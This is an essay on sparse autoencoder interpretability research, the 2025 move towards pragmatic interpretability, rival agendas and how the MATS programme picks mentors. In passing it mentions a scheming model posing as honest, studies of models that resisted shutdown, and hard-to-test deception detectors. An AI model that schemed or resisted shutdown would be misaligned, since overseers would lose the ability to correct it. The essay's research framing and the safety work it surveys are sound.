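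The reply appears to be Nanda's, since it refers to "my team". He wrote that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had failed at several other tasks, researchers kept finding faults in them, and the few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result. He would have been happy if SAEs had been a close second, but the large gap suggested to him that they weren't finding the right concepts.

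This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the team overreacted to one experiment, but a weaker one to Marks. If a perfect SAE might also do worse than a linear probe, we can't judge an SAE's quality from that result. The result still matters to someone who has to detect harmful requests, since the linear probe takes little compute and works almost perfectly.

Marks also thought that some of the lessons applied to interpretability in general. If a simple classifier beats an SAE, perhaps the task never needed interpretability. In his own research, *Sparse Feature Circuits* had used SAEs to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. He still thought the SAE method might be valuable for harder cases, where no labelled data can separate the unwanted cue from the useful one. Another commenter doubted that such cases would come up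 often, because people could put the same effort into creating the data instead.

Marks and Nanda's team disagreed mostly about which tasks to try. Marks accepted that anyone who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts had good reason to be disappointed. He also believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a rough version should be useful already, which is close to the principle behind the team's test.

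Another commenter pointed out that the test began with a human concept, while SAEs are supposed to find the model's own concepts. If the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the dataset's, a linear probe will learn the dataset's. An SAE might find the model's, which could be more useful for predicting what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs could predict when a model would refuse. That would have been a better test of the original hope for SAEs, though it wouldn't have shown whether SAEs were useful for monitoring users.

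### Can SAEs beat the baselines after all?

More than a year later, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued in *Steering LLMs?* that *AxBench* had underestimated SAEs because of the labels it used. They relabelled latents with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. For example, they labelled a latent "baseball" if it was active through much of the text in posts with that tag but not in other posts. They dropped rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 strongest matches.

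With these labels, SAEs at several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. This is a large improvement, because SAEs had scored less than 0.2 on the larger Gemma model, compared with about 0.6 for LoRA. Jørgensen and Hansen claim in the paper's full title that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but they acknowledge that SAEs are still not fully competitive with prompting.

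The comparison with LoRA is also indirect, because the LoRA scores came from the concepts in *AxBench* while the new SAE scores came from Stack Exchange tags. Prompting also did better on the new concepts, possibly because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. The results from the best 50 matches show that some latents steer well, but not that an SAE will contain a good latent for whatever concept a researcher needs.

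The paper weakens one conclusion people might draw from *AxBench*, that latents have little effect on what a model writes. The new labels mostly closed the gap between SAEs and prompting on the rating for including the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, which makes it less useful in products but still a good way for researchers to check what a latent represents. Their method also needs labelled data, so it loses some of what made SAEs attractive.

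Garriga-Alonso defends SAEs for a different reason. He wants to understand completely how language models think, and he believes finding their concepts is the only way to do this. He accepts that SAEs explain only about 80% of the variation in a model's activations. He also mentions a study in which SAEs with automatic labels seemed to work about as well on randomly initialised models as on trained ones. He thinks this probably reflects a problem with the labelling more than with the SAEs, and he expects the labels to improve as AI gets better at writing precise descriptions.

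He also has ideas for better SAEs, such as using earlier words in a text to help decide which latents should be on, though so far these are only proposals. Still, the fact that a linear probe is better at spotting harmful requests gives someone with his goal little reason to give up on SAEs. Smith and colleagues left room for this view, writing that it is extremely hard to tell which flaws in SAEs are fundamental and which are fixable.

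### From SAEs to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025, Nanda's team turned what it had learned from SAEs into a general policy in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. That experience was an important part of the case for pragmatic interpretability, but the document covered much more than SAEs, which is why Hendrycks and Ngo used it to argue about the direction of whole fields.

The team later thought it had made tactical errors in 2024, including spending months on SAE work that taught it so little. The March post suggests that this happened partly because improvements in the usual curves of accuracy against sparsity could not have shown that a linear probe was better at a practical task. The team could probably have run a comparison like the one on harmful intent before the end of 2024, when it already had both Gemma Scope and linear probes.

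Its proposed solution was to use proxy tasks, which researchers can measure now, as stand-ins for a goal they can't measure yet. For example, researchers can test whether a method detects harmful requests, though they can't test today whether it will expose a deceptive model several years from now. If a method fails a series of these tasks, researchers find out early and can move on.

Judging a method by a proxy task only works if the proxy resembles the real goal. Marks objected largely that sparse probing was a poor proxy for what SAEs might be good at, and Kantamneni and colleagues listed the same limitation in their paper. A bad proxy can make a good method look useless, just as reconstruction scores made SAEs look more useful than they were. Trying several tasks helps, and by March 2025 the team had evidence from probing, steering and unlearning. It had less evidence about discovery,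 where SAEs still seemed most promising.

The December post also repeated, more firmly, that SAEs hadn't justified the field's investment in them. The comparisons with baselines only partly support this, because none of them measured what the same people would have achieved on other projects.

### Self-correction or too much influence?

A lot of evidence suggests that Nanda was correcting himself. He had spent much of 2024 supervising work on SAEs, so he had a reputation to protect. Yet he helped two of his scholars produce one of the most thorough negative results, and he suggested a check that removed one of the SAEs' apparent advantages. His team then published its own failed prediction, pointed out where the comparison had been unfair to SAEs, and left open the possibility of returning to them. He would have had little reason to do any of this if he only wanted followers.

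The other possibility is that his change of mind carried too much weight. Most of the evidence was public before DeepMind's March post. Farrell's paper came out in 2024 and *AxBench* in January 2025, and Casper had been asking for comparisons with baselines since May 2024. But Garriga-Alonso says that opinion on SAEs seemed to turn with the post. That is one researcher's impression, and a post that brings several results together can reasonably persuade people more than any one of them. Still, if people had been following the evidence, they would probably have changed their minds more gradually.

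Some readers, like the people Garriga-Alonso thinks are overcorrecting, also took away a cruder message than the team had written. Garriga-Alonso's own essay says the team stopped working on SAEs and switched to probes, although the team's post recommended probes for monitoring and listed other topics for its future research. Nanda can't be blamed for every careless account of his views, but people who summarise a prominent researcher often drop the caveats first.

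These two explanations are compatible, because Nanda could be right to change his mind, and open about his reasons, while other people relied too heavily on his conclusion. His scholars had an extra reason to pay attention to it. In the winter of 2023–24, he had looked for applicants who shared his taste in research questions. If he kept doing so, an applicant in late 2025 had as much reason to show enthusiasm for pragmatic interpretability as earlier applicants had to show it for SAEs.

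## Were other interpretability approaches neglected, and did that change after 2025?

Several other approaches were active in 2023 and 2024. Most had only a few full-time researchers, but they had their own leaders, some had their own funding, and the main ones all survived the SAE boom. There are clearer signs that SAE researchers neglected older findings and simple baselines, which they could have used sooner. After Nanda's team lowered the priority of SAEs in March 2025, others continued SAE research.

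### What else were people working on?

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the field's methods into two groups. In reverse engineering, researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for where the network represents it. SAEs are a reverse engineering method, and linear probes are a concept-based one. The review's 29 authors include Nanda and the leaders of several rival approaches, so Nanda and these leaders knew about each other's work.

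Lee Sharkey's group developed parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_c W_c$$

The components should be simple, and only a few of them should matter for any one input. If one component handled arithmetic and another handled French, deleting the French one shouldn't change the model's answer to a sum. These components would be pieces of the computation itself, whereas an SAE describes the computation's intermediate results. The group's papers on the method began to appear in 2025, so a scholar choosing a project in early 2024 had no published version to work from.

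Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics. Jesse Hoogland's research group Timaeus and Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, use it to study how networks change during training. It starts from the fact that many settings of the parameters can work about equally well. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the solution's own. For small $\epsilon$, roughly:

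$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a network has a single parameter $w$, and its best value is 0. If the loss is $w^2$, the values of $w$ with a loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01. If the loss is $w^4$, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, which is ten times as wide. The coefficient is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A lower coefficient means the parameters can vary more without raising the loss much, which in this theory is a sign of a simpler solution.

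Timaeus estimates this number repeatedly while a network trains. A sudden change suggests that the network has just formed a new structure, so researchers know when to look for it. The group hopes to catch deceptive tendencies as they form, because it may be too late to correct them by the end of training.

Atticus Geiger is the best-known researcher on causal abstraction, which tests whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks a network adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6, then copies the activations thought to hold the subtotal from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, the first run should now output 12, which is the second run's subtotal of 9 plus the first run's 3. Causal abstraction requires a hypothesis to test, but someone using an SAE can start without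 one.

Alex Turner and Nina Rimsky led some of the early work on activation steering, in which researchers add a vector to a language model's activations. In Rimsky's version, the vector is a difference between average activations. The method needs very little compute, but *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which its effect varied widely between behaviours and was sometimes counterproductive.

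The oldest alternative comes from natural language processing, where researchers have studied the insides of language models since at least 2016. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes a community that had a popular workshop from 2018 and its own track at a major conference from 2020. Its members trained probes to find grammatical information in a model's activations, examined which words a model attended to, and looked for neurons that tracked things like sentiment. Much of this work would be familiar to Nanda's scholars.

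### How big were the alternatives?

The best estimates come from a yearly list of AI safety research, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The compilers spent about an hour on each entry in the first and two hours in the second. They used only public information and say they specialize in almost none of the topics. Their staff figures, in full-time equivalents, are guesses. Shallow Review's *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* also counts the papers and posts under each heading for 2025, but these counts depend on what the compilers included and how they classified it.

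| Approach | Staff in 2024 (guess) | Staff in 2025 (guess) | Papers and posts listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reverse engineering | 100+ | 100–200 | 33 |
| SAEs and close relatives | 10–50 | 50–100 | 44 |
| Causal abstraction | 1–10 | 10–30 | 3 |
| Singular learning theory and other work on training | "10+?" (Timaeus only) | – | 14 |
| Activation steering | – | – | 15 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | – | 30–60 | 3 |

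Parameter decomposition has no row of its own because the compilers counted it under general reverse engineering, where at least three of the 33 items are papers on splitting up weights. Work from the older language-processing community has no separate row either.

The headcount guesses can be far off. Alex Altair, who runs a small theory group, commented under *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) that his entry's range of 1–10 people should be 2. A range that wide can make a small agenda hard to assess, since ten people can support each other's work in ways that two can't.

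In early 2025, a self-described outsider asking online about bad news for SAEs guessed, without giving a source, that half of mechanistic interpretability was SAEs. Their share of the list varies widely depending on what counts as the field. SAEs make up 44 of the 202 items (22%) under all the interpretability headings for 2025, but 44 of 77 (57%) if the field includes only general reverse engineering and SAEs. Using the staff guesses for those same two headings, the share is anywhere from 20% to 50%.

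For 2024, the staff guesses put SAEs at no more than a third of those two headings. That is probably too low, because the reverse engineering entry was a catch-all that overlapped with the others. Nanda said that year, in *How the AI safety technical landscape has changed in the last year*, that SAEs were where "a lot of the top teams are focused". He thought they were very promising but not yet conclusively proven. SAEs were very likely the biggest single agenda in 2024, but the evidence supports a share of at most half the field.

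The smaller agendas also had funding. The 2024 review found about $737,000 in publicly announced funding for causal abstraction over 2023 and 2024, and about $700,000 for Timaeus. Each sum pays for a few researchers, which is less than SAEs had but enough to continue the research. These figures suggest that, at least for causal abstraction and singular learning theory, the field avoided the main danger in Zollman's model, which is that nobody is left testing an alternative. We can't tell from these lists whether these agendas should have had twenty people instead of five.

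### A simple method that deserved more attention

The most specific sign of neglect comes from MATS itself. In summer 2023, scholars working under Dan Hendrycks compared several ways of finding a concept's direction in a model's activations. Their post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, tested the directions by using them to classify text, steer the model and remove knowledge from it. They wanted to set baselines for later methods to beat.

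Almost two years later, in the discussion where Marks argued with Nanda's team about SAEs, one of the people behind this work said the results "should probably have received more attention". Linear probes had classified very well but relied mostly on accidental patterns in the data, and their directions were useless for steering. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's had worked well for both classification and steering. The results had appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, and the commenter thought they might have done better as a separate paper.

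A good probe can be bad at steering. Suppose neuron 1 carries the concept plus some noise, and neuron 2 carries only the same noise. A probe trained to make as few mistakes as possible will subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). The average activations with and without the concept differ only on neuron 1, so the difference between them points along (1, 0). The probe detects the concept better, but steering with its direction also pushes down neuron 2, which has nothing to do with the concept.

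Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in 2025, with mean differences outperforming SAEs at both detection and steering. If SAE researchers had adopted the 2023 baselines from the start, they could have learned this a year or more earlier. The scholars hadn't included SAEs in their own comparison because people were only just starting to use them.

The field did use the method, though. Nanda's own scholars used it in 2024 to find the direction that controls refusal. In the September 2025 version of his guide for newcomers, he suggests an exercise of making a happiness vector by subtracting average activations on 32 sad prompts from those on 32 happy ones. The field was slower to compare the method with SAEs than to use it.

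### The older research on language models

Saphra and Wiegreffe complain more broadly that mechanistic interpretability often reinvents the older community's methods and rediscovers its findings. They blame a historical accident. Chris Olah introduced the term in 2020, when he was studying image models, to distinguish his work from methods that highlight the most important pixels in a picture. His approach was new in that setting. When his team moved on to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field were already pursuing similar goals, but the team didn't engage with them.

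By 2019, researchers had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. People were crediting the model with what the probe had learned, so researchers began to include controls for this, a lesson that would have been particularly useful in later work on SAEs. In early 2025, a similar result about SAEs on randomly initialised models attracted attention online. Anthropic had already considered the problem. *Towards Monosemanticity* tested a model with random weights and found few interpretable latents other than those for single words. But many later SAE papers relied on automatic readability scores without such a control.

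Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their history of the subject in 2021 or 2022. Two of their three examples are guides that Nanda wrote or co-wrote. This is the most direct published link between his teaching and something newcomers missed. Someone who learned the field from his material in 2023 might not have known that another community had spent years arguing about probes, although they could have looked for that work themselves.

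The split started with Olah's move into language models, not with Nanda. Saphra and Wiegreffe aren't neutral, because they are describing the neglect of their own community. But they credit the newcomers' work on induction heads with going beyond earlier studies of attention and exciting researchers in language processing. They also say that newer research on attention more often backs up its claims with causal tests.

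A related complaint is about explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make automated decisions understandable. One critic asked online why people in mechanistic interpretability mostly ignore research by anyone who doesn't use the label, and said that the failure of SAE latents was unsurprising. The critic didn't name a method from explainable AI that would have worked better. Part of the gap between the fields comes from their different aims. As Sharkey and colleagues describe it, much of the older work is about why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability is about how it solves a whole class of problems. A method that explains single decisions well may be little help in explaining how the model solves the whole class.

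### Did SAE research shrink after March 2025?

The yearly lists seem to show SAE research growing. Their rough estimate of staff rose from 10–50 to 50–100, and the number of papers and posts listed rose from about 17 to 44. But the 2024 list included only a selection of work on each topic, while Arb Research reviewed every alignment preprint it could find for 2025, so the longer list may reflect a more thorough search.

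Research also takes time to publish. At least five of the 44 items are papers that Nanda's summer 2024 scholars worked on, including BatchTopK and the paper on canonical units. The 44 also include Kantamneni and colleagues' paper on probing, although its results were mostly bad for SAEs. Nobody seems to have counted the SAE projects that started before and after the March post, which would be necessary to see whether it changed what people chose to work on.

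The names in the lists changed more clearly. The 2024 SAE entry named ten people, including Nanda, two members of his team and one of his scholars. None of these four are among the nine people in the 2025 entry. Several of the nine are from Anthropic, and Nanda is now listed under model diffing, lie detection and pragmatic interpretability. The compilers chose only a few names for each entry, so the lists are incomplete, but the change is what we would expect if his team stopped working on SAEs and others continued.

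Anthropic continued to work on attribution graphs, which *Circuit Tracing* introduced at about the same time as the March post. Its researchers trained cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the output of that layer and every later one. For a single prompt, they can then calculate how much each active latent contributes to the others, and remove weak connections until a person can read the graph. For example, when a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, latents for Dallas might activate latents for Texas, which help produce "Austin".

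The method builds on transcoders, which two of Nanda's scholars had worked on and his team had just played down. One commenter in the discussion with Marks called Anthropic's results exciting but thought that SAEs, even with this progress, had still not achieved enough to justify the field's investment. Another liked the tools for simplifying the graphs and was glad that Anthropic no longer seemed to assume it was finding the model's one true set of concepts.

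University groups and nonprofits also kept working on SAEs. Nora Belrose of the nonprofit EleutherAI co-wrote five of the 44 items. At least six concern image or video models, which Nanda's stream had rarely studied. Nanda co-wrote at least seven, or about a sixth. Without those seven, SAEs would still have had more items than any other interpretability heading.

SAE papers were still getting into top conferences in 2026. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models to test an assumption behind much of the earlier work: that an SAE with more understandable latents is also better for steering. Their main measure was Kendall's rank coefficient, which is simple if there are no ties. Compare every possible pair of SAEs, and let $C$ be the number of pairs in which the more understandable SAE also steers better,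 and $D$ the number in which it steers worse. Then:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

A value of 1 means that the two rankings always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than chance. Wang and colleagues got about 0.30, so the more understandable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. They then selected the latents that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence about its next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method, but the more understandable SAEs no longer tended to steer better. A label that makes sense may therefore not be a good reason to choose a latent for steering.

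This study also shows that Nanda's influence on SAE research outlasted his interest in it. Three of the five SAE designs that Wang and colleagues tested came from his team or his scholars. The researchers work in Hong Kong and Shenzhen, so these designs had spread well beyond MATS.

### What did Nanda's scholars do next?

The evidence on his later scholars is patchier than for 2024, but it suggests a wider range of topics. With Clément Dumas and Julian Minder, Nanda wrote up lessons from comparing models before and after chat training. With two others, he examined why deception detectors are so hard to test. He and a colleague also investigated whether models that resisted being shut down were protecting themselves or had misunderstood ambiguous instructions. Nanda has said that a project he supervised on apparent self-preservation started with simple methods that don't look inside the model,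 and never needed more than those.

Not all of these co-authors were necessarily his scholars, but *Dreaming Vectors*, a successful application to the stream, is more direct evidence. It uses activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in ordinary English. The applicant searched for a vector that would make an oracle as confident as possible that a certain concept was present, then used that vector to steer the original model towards the concept, which often worked. These oracles didn't exist in 2023, so an applicant then would have had to examine the activations with a probe or an SAE.

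In his guide for newcomers, Nanda still lists using SAEs among four essential techniques, along with linear probes, activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) and reading the texts that most activate some part of a model. He says readers needn't worry about training an SAE. This advice is consistent with the March post.

### Is pragmatic interpretability the next point of concentration?

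There is little sign of a change in the numbers so far. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists a guess of 30–60 people working on it but only three outputs, two of them co-written by Nanda. One of the three is the December 2025 announcement itself, so the list was made far too early to show how people responded. I wouldn't put any weight on the 30–60 figure, because the entry has the same staff guess and the same names, including Sharkey and the philosopher David Chalmers, as the one for "other interpretability".

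Most work of this kind is listed under other headings. Steering, monitoring concepts, lie detection, extracting hidden knowledge and model diffing together have 55 items for 2025, compared with 44 for SAEs, though a few items appear under more than one heading. Nearly all of them must have been under way before the December announcement. Nanda's team was therefore naming a shift that had already started. His earlier work had helped it along, but many other people had joined it for their own reasons.

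Unlike the SAE projects, these 55 items also don't all depend on one technique. If steering turns out not to work, research comparing two versions of a model is unaffected. Pragmatic interpretability is mainly a standard for choosing projects, and people who share it can still work on very different things.

But the standard itself could also narrow the field. Singular learning theory may need years of mathematics before it helps with any practical task, and parameter decomposition has mostly worked on small models. A newcomer who wants measurable progress within a few weeks will usually pick something else. If most mentors adopted the same rule, such agendas could lose people without anyone having argued that they were wrong. Anthropic's team has also shifted away from complete reverse engineering, which makes this worry reasonable, but it is still a prediction.

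### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on scaling SAEs, wrote the best-known defence. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published days after the Google DeepMind post, he argued that people had dismissed complete understanding too soon. Two explanations of a model can predict the same behaviour, and this might happen when it matters most, because a scheming model would try to look like an honest one. Knowing the mechanism would distinguish the two explanations. He compared this to using a proper debugger on a program instead of printing a few values and guessing.

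Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. A researcher can check whether a proposed circuit is small, and whether the model still does the task when everything outside the circuit is switched off. His team had trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, and found circuits for simple tasks that a person could read in full. These models need far more compute than ordinary ones to reach the same ability, so the result doesn't yet help anyone understand the models people use. But it shows that progress towards complete understanding can be measured, which Nanda's team had doubted.

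Earlier that year, Sharkey and colleagues had given another argument for reverse engineering, which was that models may solve problems in ways people wouldn't think of, and a researcher who looks only for human concepts will miss them. One of their examples is Nanda's discovery that a small network does modular addition with rotations. Nobody would have trained a probe for rotations without a reason to suspect they were there. Activation oracles or other new tools might find such surprises with less work, but testing them only on known concepts won't show whether they can.

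Many people still do ambitious work. At the end of 2025, Arb Research guessed that 100–200 people were doing general reverse engineering, more than under any other interpretability heading. Some of the most discussed work of 2026 returned to individual neurons. If Cammarata is right about neurons, their neglect would be the field's closest parallel to Zollman's stomach ulcer example. However, the results that discouraged people from studying neurons came from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Nanda's stream published a paper on neurons in the middle of the SAE boom.

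## What changes were proposed, and which were made?

MATS announced in 2024 that it would devote less of its programme to interpretability, and did so within two rounds. The reduction didn't determine what the remaining interpretability scholars would work on, which is the main issue in the complaint about Nanda's stream. Outsiders proposed other changes, a few of which would have affected his stream more directly.

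### How MATS builds a portfolio of mentors

When MATS chose mentors for the winter of 2023–24, it asked six questions about each candidate:

1. How much would extra work on this agenda reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe?
2. What do trusted experts think of the person and the agenda?
3. Does the agenda have "exploration value", for example because it might lead to a new paradigm?
4. How much experience does the person have in research and mentoring?
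5. What would they do without support from MATS?
6. How would supporting them affect the ideas and talent in AI safety as a whole?

The list that MATS gave for the previous summer was nearly the same but had no question about trusted experts.

MATS wanted its "diverse portfolio of research bets" to be useful even if some of the agendas failed. It therefore can't just score every candidate mentor once and accept the top twenty, because the value of each mentor depends on who else is in the cohort. If MATS has already accepted three mentors who design new kinds of SAE, a fourth would add little, since their scholars would probably try similar ideas. But a mentor who tests whether SAEs are useful would add more to this cohort than to one with no SAE designers, because there would be more to test.

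In practice, MATS simplifies the problem by concentrating on the next round, and it is unlikely to save much money for later ones. It also chooses mentors before scholars, partly because its funding depends on how much funders like the mentors. A mentor with an unfashionable agenda may therefore reduce donations to MATS as well as take up a few places.

In summer 2023, MATS was already allocating places among mentors according to how much value one more scholar would add under each. In an example with invented numbers, an experienced mentor's first scholar is worth 10, each further scholar is worth 1 less than the one before, and a new mentor's first scholar is worth 3.5. The experienced mentor gets the first seven places, but the eighth goes to the new mentor because the experienced mentor's eighth scholar would be worth only 3.

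This rule keeps a stream small only if each extra scholar is worth noticeably less than the last. Nanda enjoyed mentoring and used a month-long training phase to pick the best applicants, so MATS could reasonably have thought that his tenth scholar was worth nearly as much as his fifth. The rule also doesn't by itself increase the variety of agendas, since the eighth place could go to a new mentor who also works on SAEs.

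The winter round shows that the number of mentors is a poor measure of how varied the research is. MATS took on 16 new mentors and kept seven existing ones, but mechanistic interpretability's share of the work still rose sharply.

### The 2023 argument about projects with clear results

After the summer 2023 round, a commenter on MATS's report objected to the mix of final projects. A third of the projects involved evaluations of what models can do or demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. The commenter worried that MATS was favouring projects with quick feedback and easily recognised results over speculative and neglected agendas.

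When another commenter asked what the shares should have been, the first commenter suggested half as much or even less, especially for evaluations, but wasn't confident. If no project belonged to both areas, halving both shares would have reduced their total from 53% to about 27%.

MATS replied that its main purpose was to support research on AI systems similar to today's, and that projects which often "touch reality" tended to have the highest expected value. It said it also supported speculative work, which that summer included agent foundations (the theory of what an ideal agent would be like), cooperation between AI systems, and activation engineering (also called activation steering). Its funders' preferences partly determined its choice of mentors. MATS mostly agreed with those preferences, but was looking for other funders so that it could support more speculative research.

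Activation steering is a good example for MATS's side, because it was still new in 2023 and many people were working on it by 2025. But the commenter also identified a pressure that would help SAEs a few months later, since better reconstruction curves were quick to produce and easy to show, although that work was tested against reality only in a narrow sense.

In 2024, another critic objected to MATS's aim of meeting the hiring needs of existing safety teams. The critic imagined a field with 10,000 people in mechanistic interpretability and ten in agent foundations. Nearly all the jobs, funding and project ideas would be in interpretability, and most researchers would call it the most promising area. A training programme that followed demand would therefore make the imbalance permanent. The critic wanted MATS to try to correct the field's direction, but accepted that this would be hard and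 that MATS had its own funding to protect.

Someone who co-wrote the report *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* agreed with part of this, writing that training more of the same kind of people has diminishing returns and that the report was meant to argue for a "diversified talent portfolio".

### What MATS changed in 2024

In its report on the winter 2023–24 round, MATS said that it would move away from "such a large interpretability dominance", set up an advisory board to help choose mentors, and support mentors in AI governance. It wanted less mechanistic interpretability and more work in three other areas:

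- evaluations
- scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors
- control, which is about keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to.

Increasing evaluations was the opposite of what the 2023 commenter had asked for.

MATS planned a modest first cut to interpretability, from 44% to 35% of scholars' research. Oversight and control would rise from 17% to 27%, and evaluations would stay about the same. MATS gave these figures in reply to a reader who noticed that the summer 2024 round still had many interpretability mentors and asked whether the change had begun.

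The next round changed more. These are the figures MATS gave for winter 2024–25, with acceptance rates worked out from them:

| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |

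"AI agency" includes agent foundations and research on cooperation between AI systems, so it is where many of the more speculative agendas went.

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Its share of scholars fell to 23%, about half its share a year earlier, though the two figures aren't quite comparable. The earlier figure is based on scholars' research and the later one on their mentors' tracks, so some work on models' internals may now be counted under oversight or evaluations.

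MATS announced this change of direction well before Nanda's team deprioritised SAEs in March 2025, so it can't have been copying him. But its portfolio policy didn't prevent concentration within interpretability. Judging by its publication lists, MATS had started to cut interpretability just as SAEs were coming to dominate its remaining interpretability work.

### Who advises MATS on mentors?

The advisory process was much more formal than the old one. MATS listed about 100 possible advisors and invited about 30, of whom 12 joined. They rated candidate mentors from 1 to 10 and recommended how many scholars each should have. MATS generally accepted anyone with an average of at least 7. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it thought its advisors might be biased. For neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who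 knew them best.

MATS didn't name the advisors at first, because it thought anonymity would make their ratings more honest. One commenter said the statistics MATS had published about the advisors weren't enough to judge the process, and suggested letting advisors choose whether to be named. MATS later published the names of those who hadn't asked to stay anonymous.

Nanda and Lee Sharkey were among the advisors who rated prospective MATS mentors. Nanda had taught newcomers and chosen his own scholars, and now he was also advising on who else could mentor. Advisors mostly rated people in their own areas, and the median candidate had four ratings. If Nanda rated a typical interpretability candidate, his score could have been about a quarter of the evidence on that person, though MATS hasn't published individual ratings.

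As safeguards, advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored their ratings of themselves. Five of the 12 advisors worked on mechanistic interpretability, so Nanda was never the only expert, and Sharkey had a rival agenda. The results also don't suggest that the advisors favored their own field, since interpretability had the lowest acceptance rate.

It would still be hard to run such a process without people like Nanda, because in a small field the people who know enough to judge a research agenda usually have one of their own.

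### Governance mentors and the supply problem

In 2024, Akash and others asked for many more governance mentors, and MATS answered that it couldn't find them. It said that several other fellowships were already using the available people, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's social scene in Berkeley. It also said it would do its best to support many of ERA's governance mentors if that fellowship closed.

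This suggests the field can be varied even if each programme specialises. For example, the PIBBSS fellowship brings established academics from other disciplines into AI safety. One of its 2024 mentors called a fellow's work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". But the argument holds only if the programmes are similar in size and keep track of each other's work.

MATS had promised at least two governance mentors for summer 2024 and then confirmed four. The following winter, 15 people applied to mentor in governance and strategy, and MATS accepted six. They had eight scholars between them, or 10% of the cohort, far below the two-thirds that ERA had planned.

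By then, MATS was no longer short of volunteer mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for 223 scholars, while MATS expected to take 80. It had to reject more than half of the mentor applicants, so the mix of mentors now depended much more on the choices of MATS and its advisors than on who was willing to teach.

### Would a cap on streams have helped?

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a fixed limit on stream size. If MATS had limited every stream to five scholars in winter 2023–24 and given five of Nanda's places to other interpretability mentors, his share of the interpretability scholars would have fallen from about 36% to about 18%. If those places had gone to mentors in other areas instead, interpretability would have fallen from 44% of the cohort to about 37%, which is close to what MATS planned for the next round anyway.

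A cap would probably have made the most difference that winter, when Nanda's scholars were publishing on SAEs and most others weren't yet. By summer, moving scholars to different mentors would have changed less. This comparison is based on short publication lists. The cap might also have sent five people to worse mentors.

The average number of fellows per mentor has since fallen sharply. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors on its *Summer 2026* page, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, compared with about three in winter 2023–24. But several mentors may share the same fellows, so the average stream may be larger than this ratio suggests, and one stream could still be very large.

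### Funding independent agendas

The critic who imagined a field of 10,000 also liked the idea of requests for proposals, in which a funder describes the research it wants and invites people to apply. These would create jobs in neglected areas, so scholars who chose those areas would have somewhere to work afterwards. Someone involved in MATS's planning had already added some requests to a profile on Manifund, a platform where selected people give out donors' money.

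Another commenter thought a new organisation could start with about $300,000, enough to pay three people and cover their computing costs for nine months. Someone replied that this was a little low. MATS said many of its former scholars had found it very difficult to raise money for new projects.

Nanda doubted that inexperienced researchers should start organisations. He said that succeeding was very hard, and much easier with more experience, so he was glad that most scholars preferred to get jobs. He thought safety teams at the large companies did useful work, had access to the most advanced models and were good places to learn engineering. When readers strongly disagreed with his comment, he asked which parts they objected to.

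His advice is probably good for most individual scholars. But if everyone follows it, the companies' safety teams will heavily influence which agendas survive, and Nanda leads one of those teams. Giving a small grant to an experienced researcher might be better than funding a new organisation run by recent MATS graduates.

### Judging agendas by agreed tests

Casper had asked for tests that researchers agree on in advance, and Nanda's team later proposed using proxy tasks in a similar way. MATS could ask mentors to name a result that would make them give up their agenda, then check for that result before offering them places again. Its published account of mentor selection describes only advisors' ratings and, for returning mentors, ratings from scholars and staff.

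A strict version of this would conflict with the 2023 commenter's proposal, because the agendas that would pass most easily are those with clear results, which the commenter wanted less of. A theory that needs five years of mathematics would fail every test until that work was done, even if it was right.

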